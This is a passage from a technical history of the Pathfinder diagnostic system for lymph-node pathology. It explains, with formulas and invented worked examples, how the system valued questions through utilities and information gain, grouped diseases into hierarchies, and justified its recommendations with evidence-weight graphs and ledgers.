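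The team gave the program a utility $u(d_j,d_k)$ for each combination of the disease a patient has, $d_j$, and the disease the pathologist diagnoses, $d_k$. The utilities had to put outcomes as different as taking antibiotics and dying on one scale. For a serious error, the team asked Nathwani to imagine being the misdiagnosed patient and to consider a pill that would cure him with probability $1-p$ and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability $p$. The utility of the error was $1-p$ at the value of $p$ where he had no preference between taking the pill and refusing it. For a minor error, they asked how much he would pay to avoid it. He valued avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death at $20, so an error he would pay $100 to avoid was equivalent to a five-in-a-million chance of death and had a utility of 0.999995.

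Given the observations so far, $\varphi$, the expected utility of making diagnosis $d$ is

$$EU(d\mid\varphi)=\sum_j p(d_j\mid\varphi)\,u(d_j,d)$$

Let $d^*$ be the diagnosis with the highest expected utility now, and $d^*_v$ the best one after the pathologist finds that feature $f$ has value $v$. The value of information is the average improvement from being able to change the diagnosis:

$$VI(f)=\sum_v p(f=v\mid\varphi)\,\big[EU(d^*_v\mid\varphi,v)-EU(d^*\mid\varphi,v)\big]$$

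Pathfinder subtracted the expense, delay and tedium of observing a feature from the value of observing it, and recommended the feature with the highest net value. If no feature had a net value above zero, it advised the pathologist to stop and make a diagnosis.

In the invented example, suppose first that a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and any mistake is worth 0. The value of information is then 0.25 for X and 0.20 for Y, so the program still recommends X if the two cost the same. Now suppose that confusing two benign diseases, or two malignant ones, is a small mistake worth 0.9, while confusing a benign disease with a malignant one is still worth 0. The value of X falls to 0.025 and the value of Y rises to 0.38. The probabilities have not changed, so Y now ranks first because some mistakes are treated as more serious than others.

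These utilities should be the patient's own, since patients differ in how they weigh a harsh treatment against the risk of a missed cancer. Questioning every patient this way would have taken too long, so the program used Nathwani's answers for everyone. Heckerman and colleagues found that changing the utilities could change the recommended diagnosis significantly, so they had Pathfinder display probabilities instead of recommending a diagnosis, and left the decision to the physicians and the patient.

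The recommended questions were much less sensitive to the utilities. In an informal study, the team compared Pathfinder with a version that assigned a utility of 1 to any diagnosis that correctly classed the disease as benign or malignant, and 0 to any other. The two versions often recommended similar features, though the team doesn't report how often. This suggests that much of a question's value came from separating benign from malignant disease.

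That would make the choices more sensible to a pathologist but no easier to explain, because with 60 diseases there are more than 3,500 possible misdiagnoses, and each can contribute to the value of a question. Unlike information gain, the formula also gives an observation no value unless at least one possible result would change the diagnosis. This is a drawback, because a pathologist may reasonably want to look at a feature that would only make the present diagnosis more secure.

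### Looking one question ahead

Ideally the program would compare complete plans, such as "look for necrosis, and if it is prominent, order a further test". With $n$ features left to observe, there are more than $2^n$ plans, or over a million for 20 features. Pathfinder instead valued each feature as if the pathologist would make a diagnosis immediately after observing it, a shortcut taken from Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program. Decision theorists call this a *myopic* analysis.

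A myopic program can stop too soon. Suppose disease A has a probability of 0.9 and disease B has a probability of 0.1, and only a correct diagnosis has any value. Two independent tests are each positive in 50 percent of patients with B and 10 percent of those with A. One positive result raises the probability of B to 0.36, which isn't enough to change the diagnosis, so each test on its own is worth nothing. Two positive results raise it to 0.74, which is enough to change the diagnosis to B. If the tests are cheap, the pathologist should therefore do both, but a program that values them one at a time will recommend neither. Choosing by information gain avoids this problem, because a single positive result still changes the probabilities.

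How often this happens in practice is less clear. Gorry and Barnett found that looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their program for congenital heart disease. Heckerman and colleagues had not run a similar experiment on Pathfinder and relied on Nathwani's opinion. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* goes beyond the Pathfinder group's methods by proposing an approximate way to take sequences of tests into account.

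Nathwani was almost always impressed by the questions that the shortcut produced, but Heckerman and colleagues report in their 1989 update that straightforward decision-theoretic reasoning could make the program's behaviour seem confusing or counterintuitive to other users. The reactions may have differed because Nathwani had supplied the probabilities and knew the diseases well enough to see which ones an unexpected question might distinguish. The program was intended for general pathologists, who needed help because they lacked that knowledge.

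## Grouping diseases into a problem-solving hierarchy

The users who found Pathfinder's questions confusing tended to think in broader categories than the program did. Early versions chose each question by comparing individual diseases, the most specific categories in the knowledge base. Heckerman and colleagues report that users preferred to reason about groups of similar diseases and to work through the parts of a problem in a particular order.

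In their 1986 paper, Horvitz and colleagues treated this as a problem of explanation. Most researchers trying to explain probabilistic programs left the analysis unchanged and wrote software to summarise its main points. The Pathfinder team instead simplified the analysis by giving the program fewer hypotheses to compare.

Horvitz supported this choice with research on memory. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, and a 1965 experiment by Waugh and Norman put the limit at two when there are distractions. A list of 60 diseases is far beyond either number. These results are a good reason to keep the number of hypotheses small, but they don't show which diseases to group together, so the team turned to pathologists for that.

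### The groups that pathologists used

One of the hierarchies that the team recorded sorts lymph-node diseases by their nature and origin:

- All diseases
  - Benign
  - Malignant
    - Metastatic (spread to the lymph node from elsewhere)
    - Primary (began in the lymph node)
      - Hodgkin's lymphoma
      - Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma

A pathologist who follows this tree begins with features that separate benign from malignant diseases. Once only malignant diseases remain, the pathologist looks for features that separate primary from metastatic ones. If metastatic diseases are ruled out, the next choice is between Hodgkin's and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The pathologist compares individual diseases only when all the remaining diseases belong to the same bottom-level group. The list may start with dozens of diseases, but the pathologist considers only two groups at each step.

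MDX used a similar tree to decide which diseases to consider, whereas Pathfinder used one to decide what to ask.

Other pathologists divided the same diseases differently. Nathwani sorted malignant diseases first by the kind of cell that was multiplying, such as cells from the centre of a follicle or from the mantle zone around it, and then by details such as cell size. A trainee whom Nathwani had singled out as especially gifted at lymph-node diagnosis grouped diseases by large patterns in the tissue, for example by whether the node's normal architecture was intact and whether the pattern was diffuse.

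These trees differ in which diseases they put close together. A tree that first divides diseases into benign and malignant separates mononucleosis from Hodgkin's disease immediately. But the two can look alike under the microscope, so a tree based on appearance might keep them together until much later. Pople had complained that INTERNIST-1 gave each disease only one place in its hierarchy. The groups in a Pathfinder tree couldn't overlap either, but the team avoided some of this problem by collecting several trees.

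Pathologists also made temporary groups that depended on the state of the case. They might want to compare the leading disease with all the others, or the two most likely malignant diseases with everything else. The diseases in "everything else" have nothing in common except that they are not the ones of interest at that moment.

The evidence for all these habits comes from the team's observation of several pathologists involved in the project. It shows that experts group diseases differently, but not how common each way of grouping is among general pathologists, the program's intended users.

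### Calculating with groups

To find the right level of the tree, a program can look for the smallest group that contains every disease on the differential, and then compare the groups directly beneath it. If mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease are both on the list, only the top group contains them both, so the comparison is between benign and malignant. If the list has narrowed to a metastatic carcinoma and several lymphomas, the smallest group is "malignant", and the comparison is between primary and metastatic. If only subtypes of Hodgkin's disease remain, there are no smaller groups to compare, and the program goes back to comparing individual diseases.

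The probability of a group $G$, given the observations so far, $\varphi$, is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

$$p(G\mid\varphi)=\sum_{d\in G}p(d\mid\varphi)$$

The sum is valid because Pathfinder assumed that the patient has exactly one of the diseases. It can make a long list much easier to read. In one case, Pathfinder had 62 diseases under consideration. The most likely was florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles, at 0.22, followed by a type of follicular lymphoma at 0.17 and AIDS at 0.12. Grouping the 62 diseases gave this picture:

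| Group | Diseases | Probability | Most likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 25 | 0.60 | florid follicular hyperplasia (0.22), AIDS (0.12) |
| Lymphoma | 28 | 0.38 | small cleaved follicular lymphoma (0.17), nodular-sclerosing Hodgkin's disease (0.09) |
| Metastatic | 9 | 0.01 | carcinoma (0.004), Kaposi's sarcoma (0.002) |

A pathologist could not easily have seen from the ungrouped list that the chance of lymphoma or metastatic disease was about 39 percent.

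To compare groups, the program also needs to know how likely each value of a feature is in each group. This is an average over the diseases in the group, weighted by how likely each disease is at present. If features are independent once the disease is known, the formula is

$$p(f=v\mid G,\varphi)=\sum_{d\in G}p(f=v\mid d)\,\frac{p(d\mid\varphi)}{p(G\mid\varphi)}$$

The weights change as the case proceeds. Suppose a feature occurs in 80 percent of patients with one benign disease and 20 percent of patients with another. If those are the only benign diseases left and they are equally likely, the feature has a probability of 0.5 in the benign group. If later observations make the first disease nine times as likely as the second, the probability rises to 0.74, although the knowledge base has not changed.

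A program therefore can't discard the individual diseases and treat "benign" as one large disease with fixed characteristics. Pathfinder still revised the probability of every disease after each answer. It used the groups to choose questions and to justify those choices.

The information gain for groups has the same form as the one for diseases:

$$IG_G(f)=H(G)-\sum_v p(f=v\mid\varphi)\,H(G\mid f=v)$$

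Here $H(G)$ is the uncertainty about which group contains the patient's disease. The program recommends the feature with the highest gain. After the pathologist replies, it looks again for the right level.

There is an exact relation between the two kinds of gain. A feature's gain for individual diseases equals its gain for groups plus whatever it reveals about the disease within each group:

$$IG(f)=IG_G(f)+\sum_G p(G\mid\varphi)\,IG(f\mid G)$$

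The last term, $IG(f\mid G)$, is the gain the feature would have if the pathologist already knew that the disease was in group $G$. Grouping removes this term, so the score for groups can never exceed the score for diseases. The two are equal only when the feature doesn't help separate diseases within any group.

Information gain treats every confusion between two groups as equally serious. When that assumption was acceptable, Pathfinder used information gain as a fast substitute for the value of information. Horvitz justified the substitution by citing *Myopic Policies in Sequential Classification* (Ben-Bassat, 1978), which compared several rules for choosing one feature at a time and found none consistently better than the others. This is reassuring about average performance, but rules that do equally well on average may still choose different questions for the same patient.

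When the difference between mistakes mattered, Pathfinder could calculate the value of information for groups. It then needed a utility for each combination of the group that contains the patient's disease and the group the pathologist diagnoses. Horvitz described several ways to get these utilities:

- Give a utility of 1 to the right group and 0 to any wrong one. This requires no further questions to an expert.
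- Ask an expert for the utilities in advance. This works for a fixed hierarchy but not for groups that a user invents during a case.
- Calculate them from the utilities for individual diseases, by taking either the average or the lowest value over all the pairs of diseases in the two groups.

The calculated values can be misleading because they don't account for the current probability of each disease. Suppose a group contains a slow-growing lymphoma and an aggressive one, and the utility of missing the diagnosis is 0.99 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The average is 0.745 and the minimum is 0.5. If the patient almost certainly has the slow-growing disease, both values greatly exaggerate the harm of a mistake.

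### The effect on the choice of question

An invented example with two benign diseases (B1 and B2) and two malignant ones (M1 and M2) illustrates the effect of grouping. When the program compared individual diseases, it ranked feature X, which separates B1 and M1 from B2 and M2, above feature Y, which is much more common in malignant cases.

If the program compares benign with malignant instead, the gain from X drops from 1 bit to zero, because X is equally common in both groups. The gain from Y stays at 0.531 bits, because all the information it provides is about the group. The program now asks about Y first, and it can explain that Y helps to tell whether the disease is malignant, which a pathologist will understand at once.

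How much is lost by grouping diseases depends on how they are treated. The last column of this table assumes that all malignant diseases need one treatment and all benign diseases another.

| Features observed | Uncertainty about the disease | Uncertainty about the group | Chance of naming the disease correctly | Chance of choosing the right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.50 |
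| X only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y only | 1.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| X and Y | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the pathologist asks only one question, asking Y instead of X leaves 0.469 more bits of uncertainty about the disease. Asking both questions removes this difference. If treatment depends only on malignancy, asking Y raises the chance of choosing the correct treatment from 0.5 to 0.9, while asking X leaves it at 0.5.

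The example also shows the difficulty of deciding when to move down the tree. After the pathologist reports that Y is present, the malignant group has a probability of 0.9, but the benign group is still possible. A program that waits until it has eliminated one group will keep comparing the two, and X does not help separate them. It will therefore never prompt the pathologist for X, although X would double the chance of naming the disease. To reach X, the program has to move down once no remaining feature can separate the groups, or once one group is likely enough. Waiting for elimination works best when the knowledge base contains many zero probabilities, but Nathwani had found that some of his zeros ruled out the correct disease.

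### When grouping costs something

The greatest danger is that the groups don't match the decision the pathologist has to make. In the example, each group had its own treatment. If B1 and M1 needed one treatment, and B2 and M2 another, X would determine the treatment and Y wouldn't help, but a program that compared benign with malignant would still begin with Y. In lymph-node pathology, dividing diseases into benign and malignant is a safe place to start because many of the worst mistakes involve confusing the two. Grouping diseases by appearance is riskier, since diseases that look alike can need very different treatment.

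Grouping diseases can also make the program ask an unnecessary question. Suppose that, among the original four diseases, an easily observed feature W perfectly separates benign from malignant, while a more laborious feature Z has a different value for each disease. Both features provide 1 bit of information about which group the disease belongs to, so the program recommends W because it is easier to observe. If the pathologist needs to name the disease, the program must then ask about Z as well, and the effort spent on W was unnecessary. When the program compares individual diseases instead, Z provides 2 bits and W only 1.

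Pathologists who study subtypes of disease have good reason to avoid grouping even diseases that currently have the same treatment and outlook, because researchers may later find a more specific therapy for one of them. Pathfinder kept a setting for these users, and for clinical trials and teaching, that gave every distinction between diseases equal weight.

Horvitz maintained that grouping could make the program's questions more natural without making them significantly worse. The informal study of Pathfinder's utilities offers some support. The simpler version gave value only to correctly distinguishing benign from malignant disease, so it was in effect choosing questions for two groups, and Heckerman and colleagues often got similar recommendations from it. However, the comparison covered only the top division of one hierarchy, and grouping is more likely to worsen the questions further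 down or in a tree based on appearance.

The full set of utilities can thus lead to many of the same questions without the groups, just as unequal penalties for mistakes put Y first in the invented example. The groups allow a shorter explanation of the choice, which is that Y separates two familiar categories. Without them, the explanation would be a sum over every possible way of mistaking one disease for another.

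Grouping diseases also reduces computation. With 60 diseases, the program has to consider 3,600 combinations of actual and diagnosed disease each time it evaluates a question, but with three groups it has to consider only nine combinations of groups. In a later paper, Horvitz reported that the physicians' hierarchies had made Pathfinder faster as well as easier to explain.

### Switching between hierarchies

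By 1989 the team had a collection of hierarchies from experts and trainees, and no reason to impose one on everyone. *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1989) describes a facility that lets Pathfinder reason about any classes of disease at different levels of detail. Developers or users could define a library of disease groups and nest them in "strategic scripts", sequences of smaller problems that physicians already know.

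The facility could show several windows, each with the same differential in a different grouping. A pathologist clicked on one to make it active, and Pathfinder then recommended questions for separating its groups. When the pathologist reported a new observation, the program updated every window.

In one case, nine diseases remained: seven types of Hodgkin's lymphoma and two of non-Hodgkin's. One window showed a probability of 0.999 that the disease was Hodgkin's. Another compared the leading disease, nodular-sclerosing Hodgkin's disease, at 0.473, with the other eight together, at 0.527. A question can't remove more uncertainty than there is, and only about 0.01 bits remained between Hodgkin's and non-Hodgkin's, compared with almost 1 bit between the leading disease and its rivals. The pathologist could make the second window active and ask for features that might rule out the rivals, without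 first ruling out the remaining 0.001 probability of non-Hodgkin's.

This arrangement makes the user partly responsible for the order of the questions. If the pathologist has chosen to separate benign from malignant disease, the program doesn't have to explain why that problem comes first, only why it recommends a particular feature for solving it. The arrangement suits an expert with a settled way of working. A general pathologist who came to Pathfinder for guidance might not know which grouping the case required, and a bad choice would lead to unhelpful questions.

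The order also mattered to pathologists for practical reasons. Some features are visible at low magnification and others only at high magnification, and pathologists differed in how much they minded when the program made them go back and forth between lenses. They also differed in how readily they would switch between groupings or levels of detail. A score based only on information does not account for these preferences.

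Horvitz suggested that a future program could choose the level of detail itself by learning each user's preferences and weighing the information lost by grouping against the gain in clarity. Such a program would need to measure clarity, which is harder than calculating the lost information. A loss of 0.469 bits follows from the probabilities, but the benefit of a question the pathologist understands depends on what the pathologist does with it.

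### An earlier test of simplified questioning

Moshe Ben-Bassat and Dov Teeni had already measured how well a program performs when it copies some of the shortcuts people take in diagnosis. In a related study, *Pattern classification for diagnostic purposes* (1983), Zakay, Teeni and Ben-Bassat used a microcomputer to show 25 people a table of seven illnesses and 11 possible tests, and asked them to identify the illness with as few tests as possible. The researchers analysed both the participants' choices and what they said about them.

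Ben-Bassat and Teeni (1984), in *Human-Oriented Information Acquisition in Sequential Pattern Classification*, turned two human habits into strategies for a program. People tend to consider only some of the possible classes, such as diseases, and they are influenced by how likely each class seemed earlier, not just by how likely it is now. The experiments compared four such strategies with the standard method, in which the program considers every class whenever it chooses a feature:

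| Strategy | What the program considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | all classes | among the best |
| 1 | a subset of classes, revised as probabilities change | no significant difference from the standard method |
| 2 | a subset that stays the same for several steps | significantly worse |
| 3 | the most probable class against all the others together | significantly worse |
| 4 | a "triggered" class against all the others together | significantly worse |

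A program can thus ignore some of the possibilities with little apparent loss, provided it keeps reconsidering which ones to ignore. The poor result for strategy 3 is relevant to Pathfinder because one of Pathfinder's groupings compared the leading disease with all the others. A plausible reason for the result is that the strategy gives no weight to separating the other classes from one another. If the leading disease turns out to be wrong, the program may have little information about which of the rest is right. Pathfinder's users could switch to another grouping after one or two questions, so they didn't have to use this comparison for the whole case, but the result is a good reason not to make it the default.

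The good result for strategy 1 does not establish that Pathfinder's hierarchies were harmless, because the experiments did not test a hierarchy of disease groups. Strategy 1 drops classes from the calculation, whereas dividing diseases into benign and malignant keeps every disease but stops distinguishing between those in the same group. The features in the experiments also had only two values each, while Pathfinder's had between two and ten.

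Ben-Bassat and Teeni had a purpose close to the Pathfinder team's. They wanted a decision aid that could match its operator's priorities in seeking information. They also thought a program could help train people to use their own style as well as possible, or to replace an inefficient style with a better one still within human limits.

### Groups built from consequences

Pathfinder grouped diseases the way physicians habitually did, but diseases in such a group don't necessarily have similar consequences for the patient. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, written in the early 1990s, Horvitz and Klein (2013) describe a program called TUBA that instead groups two diseases together if failing to distinguish them would do little harm.

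TUBA measures this harm by the *span* of utilities in a group. Let $u(a,d)$ be the utility of action $a$, such as a treatment, for a patient who has disease $d$. For a group $C$, the span of an action is the difference between its best and worst results:

$$\text{span}(a,C)=\max_{d\in C}u(a,d)-\min_{d\in C}u(a,d)$$

The maximum span is the largest value of this difference across all available actions. When the decision maker knows only the group, the outcome of any action can vary by at most this amount. If the user sets a lower tolerance, the groups are smaller and more numerous.

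Suppose each disease in the invented example has its own treatment. The right treatment is worth 1, the treatment for the other disease of the same kind is worth 0.9, and a treatment for the wrong kind is worth 0. The group of B1 and B2 has a maximum span of 0.1, because the treatment for either disease is worth 1 or 0.9 for a patient in that group, and a treatment for a malignant disease is always worth 0. The group of B1 and M1 has a maximum span of 1, because the treatment for B1 is worth 1 for B1 and 0 for M1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the only possible groups of more than one disease are the familiar benign and malignant ones. If every wrong treatment is worth 0, however, every pair has a maximum span of 1, and the same tolerance allows no such groups.

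Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so TUBA builds a tree step by step. It starts with each disease in a group of its own, merges the two closest groups, and repeats this until one group remains. The height of each merger in the tree records how different the merged groups were. The distance between two diseases can be their span, or a distance calculated from all the differences between their utilities:

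$$D(d_1,d_2)=\sqrt{\sum_a\,[u(a,d_1)-u(a,d_2)]^2}$$

Horvitz and Klein generally preferred to define the distance between two groups as the distance between their least similar members. If the program used the most similar members, it could join two groups because of one close pair, even if there was a serious difference between the others.

The groups depend on what people value. Horvitz and Klein illustrate this with an imaginary robot that collects rubbish in a university department. When its designers care mainly about how much it collects, they can treat classrooms, offices and hallways as one kind of place. After complaints that the robot disrupts classes, they give most weight to keeping it unobtrusive, and TUBA groups hallways with stairwells, and classrooms with offices and restrooms. A patient who fears a harsh treatment more than a delayed diagnosis might likewise need different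 disease groups from a patient with the opposite priorities.

A program that has grouped diseases still has to choose between actions. Horvitz and Klein show that it can weight the utilities in each group by the current probabilities of the diseases, which corrects the problem with simple averages. But if the program recalculates the weights after every answer, it must keep all the detailed numbers, and it gets the same expected utilities as it would without groups. In that case, grouping simplifies the presentation but doesn't reduce the amount of calculation.

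Another method keeps only the best and worst utility of each action in each group. The program accepts an action if its worst expected utility is at least as high as the best expected utility of every other action. In the example, the malignant group has a probability of 0.9 once Y is found. Treating for M1 then has an expected utility of at least 0.81, while treating for either benign disease has at most 0.1. The program can therefore exclude the treatments for both benign diseases, but it can't choose between the treatments for M1 and M2 because treating for M2 might have an expected utility as high as 0.9.

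Horvitz and Klein used TUBA to group both diseases and treatments, based on Pathfinder's utilities for 3,600 outcomes in lymph-node disease. The treatment groups included therapy for infections, for Hodgkin's lymphomas and for non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, which resemble divisions that pathologists already made. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the utilities had come from records of patient outcomes, because they were Nathwani's judgements.

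HIV stood apart when diseases were grouped, as one would expect of a disease much more serious than most infections. When treatments were grouped, however, AIDS therapy fell into a large group with therapies for benign and infectious diseases. The treatments of the time had relatively few side effects, so giving them to the wrong patient did little harm, and waiting for the right therapy did little harm to patients with many of the other diseases in that group. A hierarchy for finding the disease might therefore separate HIV early, while one for choosing a treatment could leave it among the other infections.

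Such groups could make a program's questions more useful without making them easier to explain. A pathologist knows what "malignant" means, but may not recognise a set of diseases grouped only because their utilities are similar. Horvitz and Klein demonstrated TUBA on utility models but did not test whether physicians found its groups natural.

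## Showing the evidence behind a recommended question

Pathfinder justified its questions with a bar graph that compared two hypotheses, which could be single diseases or groups of diseases. The graph showed how strongly each possible answer would favor one hypothesis over the other.

### The graph for monocytoid cells

Heckerman and colleagues show the graph for the case in which Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells after three observations about the follicles. The two most likely diseases are then the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia. The graph has one bar for each value of the feature. The bar's direction shows which disease that value would favour, and its length shows how strongly.

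| Monocytoid cells | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Absent | slightly favours florid follicular hyperplasia |
| Present | strongly favours early AIDS |
| Prominent | strongly favours early AIDS |
| Confluent (merging into sheets) | favours neither |

The window also shows the cost of the observation, which is negligible here. INTERNIST-1 had printed only the names of the diseases it was trying to distinguish. Pathfinder's graph also shows what each answer would mean, so a pathologist can quickly see why the feature is worth examining.

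The graph leaves out every other disease on the list, although all of them can contribute to a question's score. Sometimes a question scores well only because it separates the leading diseases from the ones left out. In the invented example with two benign and two malignant diseases, feature X is always present in B1 and M1 and never in B2 or M2. Suppose B1 and M1 now lead with a probability of 0.3 each, while B2 and M2 have 0.2 each. If the program compares individual diseases, it recommends X, which gains 0.971 bits, over Y, which gains 0.531. But the pathologist would see an empty graph for X. It would have no bar for "present", because X is equally common in the two leaders, and none for "absent", because that answer would eliminate both.

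The graph also doesn't show how likely each answer is, and a long bar is a poor reason to look for something that almost never occurs. It shows why monocytoid cells are relevant but not why they come first, because it doesn't compare them with the other features the pathologist could have examined.

### What the length of a bar means

The length of each bar is an evidence weight, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The definition comes from writing Bayes's theorem in terms of odds, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. After an observation $e$, the odds are

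$$\frac{p(H_1\mid e)}{p(H_2\mid e)}=\frac{p(H_1)}{p(H_2)}\times\frac{p(e\mid H_1)}{p(e\mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Its logarithm is the evidence weight:

$$W(e)=\log_2\frac{p(e\mid H_1)}{p(e\mid H_2)}$$

A positive weight favours $H_1$, a negative weight favours $H_2$, and a weight of zero favours neither. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's theorem into addition, so the new log odds are the old log odds plus the weight.

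Weights from several observations also add up, if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. In that case $p(e_1,e_2\mid H)=p(e_1\mid H)\,p(e_2\mid H)$ for both hypotheses, the likelihood ratios multiply, and their logarithms add:

$$W(e_1,e_2)=W(e_1)+W(e_2)$$

According to Henrion and colleagues, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out in 1878 that this measure was convenient, and Alan Turing and others later rediscovered it.

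In the invented example, feature Y is nine times as probable in malignant disease as in benign disease (0.9 against 0.1), so finding it has a weight of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, and not finding it has a weight of about −3.17 bits. If malignant and benign disease were equally likely beforehand, finding Y raises the odds of malignancy from 1:1 to 9:1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

Y's information gain was only 0.531 bits. The gain is an average over the possible answers and depends on how much uncertainty there is to remove. If the probability of malignancy were already 0.999, Y's bars would be just as long, but its gain would be less than 0.003 bits, because neither answer could bring the probability below 0.99. The bars show how strong the evidence from an answer would be, but a pathologist also needs the current probabilities to judge whether the question is worth asking.

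### A ledger for the diagnosis

Once the observations are in, a physician can use the same weights to see why a program favours one disease over another. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones built this kind of explanation into GLADYS, a system developed in Glasgow for patients with dyspepsia (indigestion), which they described in 1984. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* describes the explanation as a table of the factors that contribute to the conclusion and those that conflict with it. Henrion and colleagues call such tables "evidence ledger sheets" because the program adds the weights for a hypothesis and subtracts the weights against it.

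Here is a ledger with invented numbers for two diseases, A and B, when A starts with a probability of 0.2:

| Entry | Probability if A | Probability if B | Weight for A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, 1 to 4 | – | – | −2.00 |
| Finding 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.17 |
| Finding 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +1.00 |
| Finding 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Balance | – | – | +1.17 |

A balance of 1.17 bits means odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, for disease A. The physician can see that the conclusion depends mostly on finding 1. If the physician has reason to doubt that finding, striking out its line returns the balance to −2 bits and the probability to 0.2. A rule trace in MYCIN listed the rules behind a conclusion, but it had no column of opposing evidence that a physician could total in this way.

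Reggia and Perricone (1985), in *Answer justification in medical decision support systems based on Bayesian classification*, also used evidence weights to explain how a finding affects belief in two diseases. Reggia, Perricone and colleagues (1985), in *Answer Justification in Diagnostic Expert Systems*, discussed programs that look for diseases that can account for the findings. They divided answer justification into two tasks, explaining why a disease is on the differential diagnosis and explaining why it ranks where it does. A ledger works well for explaining how two diseases rank against each other. Why a disease is on the list is much less interesting in a program like Pathfinder, because a disease stays there until the pathologist reports a finding that, according to the knowledge base, is impossible in that disease.

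The arithmetic in a ledger assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known. In their 1989 update, Heckerman and colleagues called that assumption "highly inaccurate" for lymph nodes. Suppose two findings always occur together and each has a weight of 3.17 bits. A ledger that lists them separately adds 6.34 bits and raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.988. The correct figure is 0.9, because the second finding adds no information to the first. A correct ledger for version IV of Pathfinder would need one entry for each cluster of dependent features rather than one for each feature.

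### Putting groups on the graph

A graph that compares two diseases can show only a small part of a long list. With 62 diseases, there are 1,891 possible pairs. If the graph compares benign disease with everything else, however, one set of bars covers all 62. The weights come from the average probability of each answer in each group:

$$W_G(v)=\log_2\frac{p(f=v\mid G_1,\varphi)}{p(f=v\mid G_2,\varphi)}$$

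In the invented example, a graph that compares malignant with benign disease has two equally long bars for feature Y, pointing in opposite directions. It has no bars for feature X, because X is equally common in both groups. This agrees with the program's choice of Y when it selects questions by group. The comparison includes every disease, since each belongs to one of the two groups.

In the facility that Horvitz and colleagues built, the bars on the graph can change direction when a pathologist switches groupings, as they did in the case with 62 diseases. Florid follicular hyperplasia was the leading disease, and Pathfinder recommended examining the medullary sinuses, channels in the inner part of the lymph node. Open sinuses were evidence against florid follicular hyperplasia when the graph compared it with all the other diseases, but they favoured the benign group, which includes it,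 when the graph compared benign diseases with lymphomas and metastatic diseases.

There is no contradiction here. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that the sinuses are open in 40 percent of patients with florid follicular hyperplasia, 90 percent of patients with other benign diseases and 20 percent of patients with lymphomas or metastatic diseases. Finding them open would then have these effects:

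| Hypothesis, compared with all other diseases | Probability before | Probability after | Weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florid follicular hyperplasia | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.44 |
| Benign disease | 0.60 | 0.84 | +1.84 |

The other benign diseases gain more probability than florid follicular hyperplasia loses. Florid follicular hyperplasia usually goes away without treatment, so a pathologist who looked only at the first comparison might take the open sinuses as bad news. The second comparison shows that open sinuses make cancer less likely. Both graphs are correct, and which one is useful depends on whether the pathologist is trying to name the disease or rule out malignancy.

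### Why the weights of groups cannot simply be added

A similar ledger for a group of diseases would have one line for each finding and a balance for or against malignancy. It can be badly wrong even if the findings are independent within each disease, because they may not be independent within the group.

Suppose two features are always present in M1 and never present in M2, and M1 and M2 are equally likely. Given only that the disease is malignant, each feature has a probability of 0.5. If the features were independent within the malignant group, the probability of finding both would be 0.25. It is 0.5, because both are present whenever the disease is M1. If the disease is malignant and the first feature is present, the disease must be M1, so the second feature must be present as well.

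To see the effect on a ledger, suppose that each feature is also present in half of all benign cases, and that the two are independent there. Each feature is equally common in the two groups, so each line of the ledger has a weight of zero, whether the feature is present or absent. The true weights are very different:

| Observation | Probability if benign | Probability if malignant | Ledger balance for malignancy | True weight for malignancy |
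|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 bit |
| First present, second absent | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | malignancy ruled out |
| First absent, second present | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | malignancy ruled out |
| Both absent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 bit |

Finding one feature without the other would prove to a pathologist that the disease was benign, but the ledger showed no evidence either way.

The size of the discrepancy has a simple formula. If features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent in each disease, the probability of finding both in group $G$ is

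$$p(f_1,f_2\mid G)=p(f_1\mid G)\,p(f_2\mid G)+C$$

$C$ is the covariance between the two features' probabilities across the diseases in the group, weighted by how likely each disease is. It is positive if the diseases that tend to produce one feature also tend to produce the other, and negative if they tend to produce one without the other. In the example, $C$ is 0.25 for malignant disease. $C$ is zero when at least one of the features is equally common in every disease in the group. Two features like Y, which is equally common in both malignant diseases and equally common in both benign ones, would therefore cause no trouble.

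The same difficulty affects a ledger that compares a single disease with "any other disease", since the others are a group too. Among the methods that Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* tested on Pathfinder, one assumes that findings are independent given each disease, and another also assumes that they are independent given the *absence* of each disease. The absence of one disease leaves all the others on the list, and these may produce quite different findings. The ledger for diseases A and B avoids the problem because it compares one disease with one other.

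This error did not affect Pathfinder's diagnoses, because the program revised the probability of each disease separately and only then added the probabilities within each group. A graph for the next question is also correct if the program calculates it from the current probabilities. The error comes from adding bars from graphs that were all calculated at the same point in the case.

A program could instead recalculate the weights after every observation and record the weight of each new observation at that point. The total would then be right, but each feature's weight would depend on the order. If the pathologist finds both features in the example, the first one recorded gets a weight of zero and the second gets 1 bit. A physician who read the ledger as a ranking of the evidence would conclude that only one feature mattered, although the two are interchangeable. Listing both features on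 a single line would be more accurate but would make the explanation longer.

### Explanations without numbers

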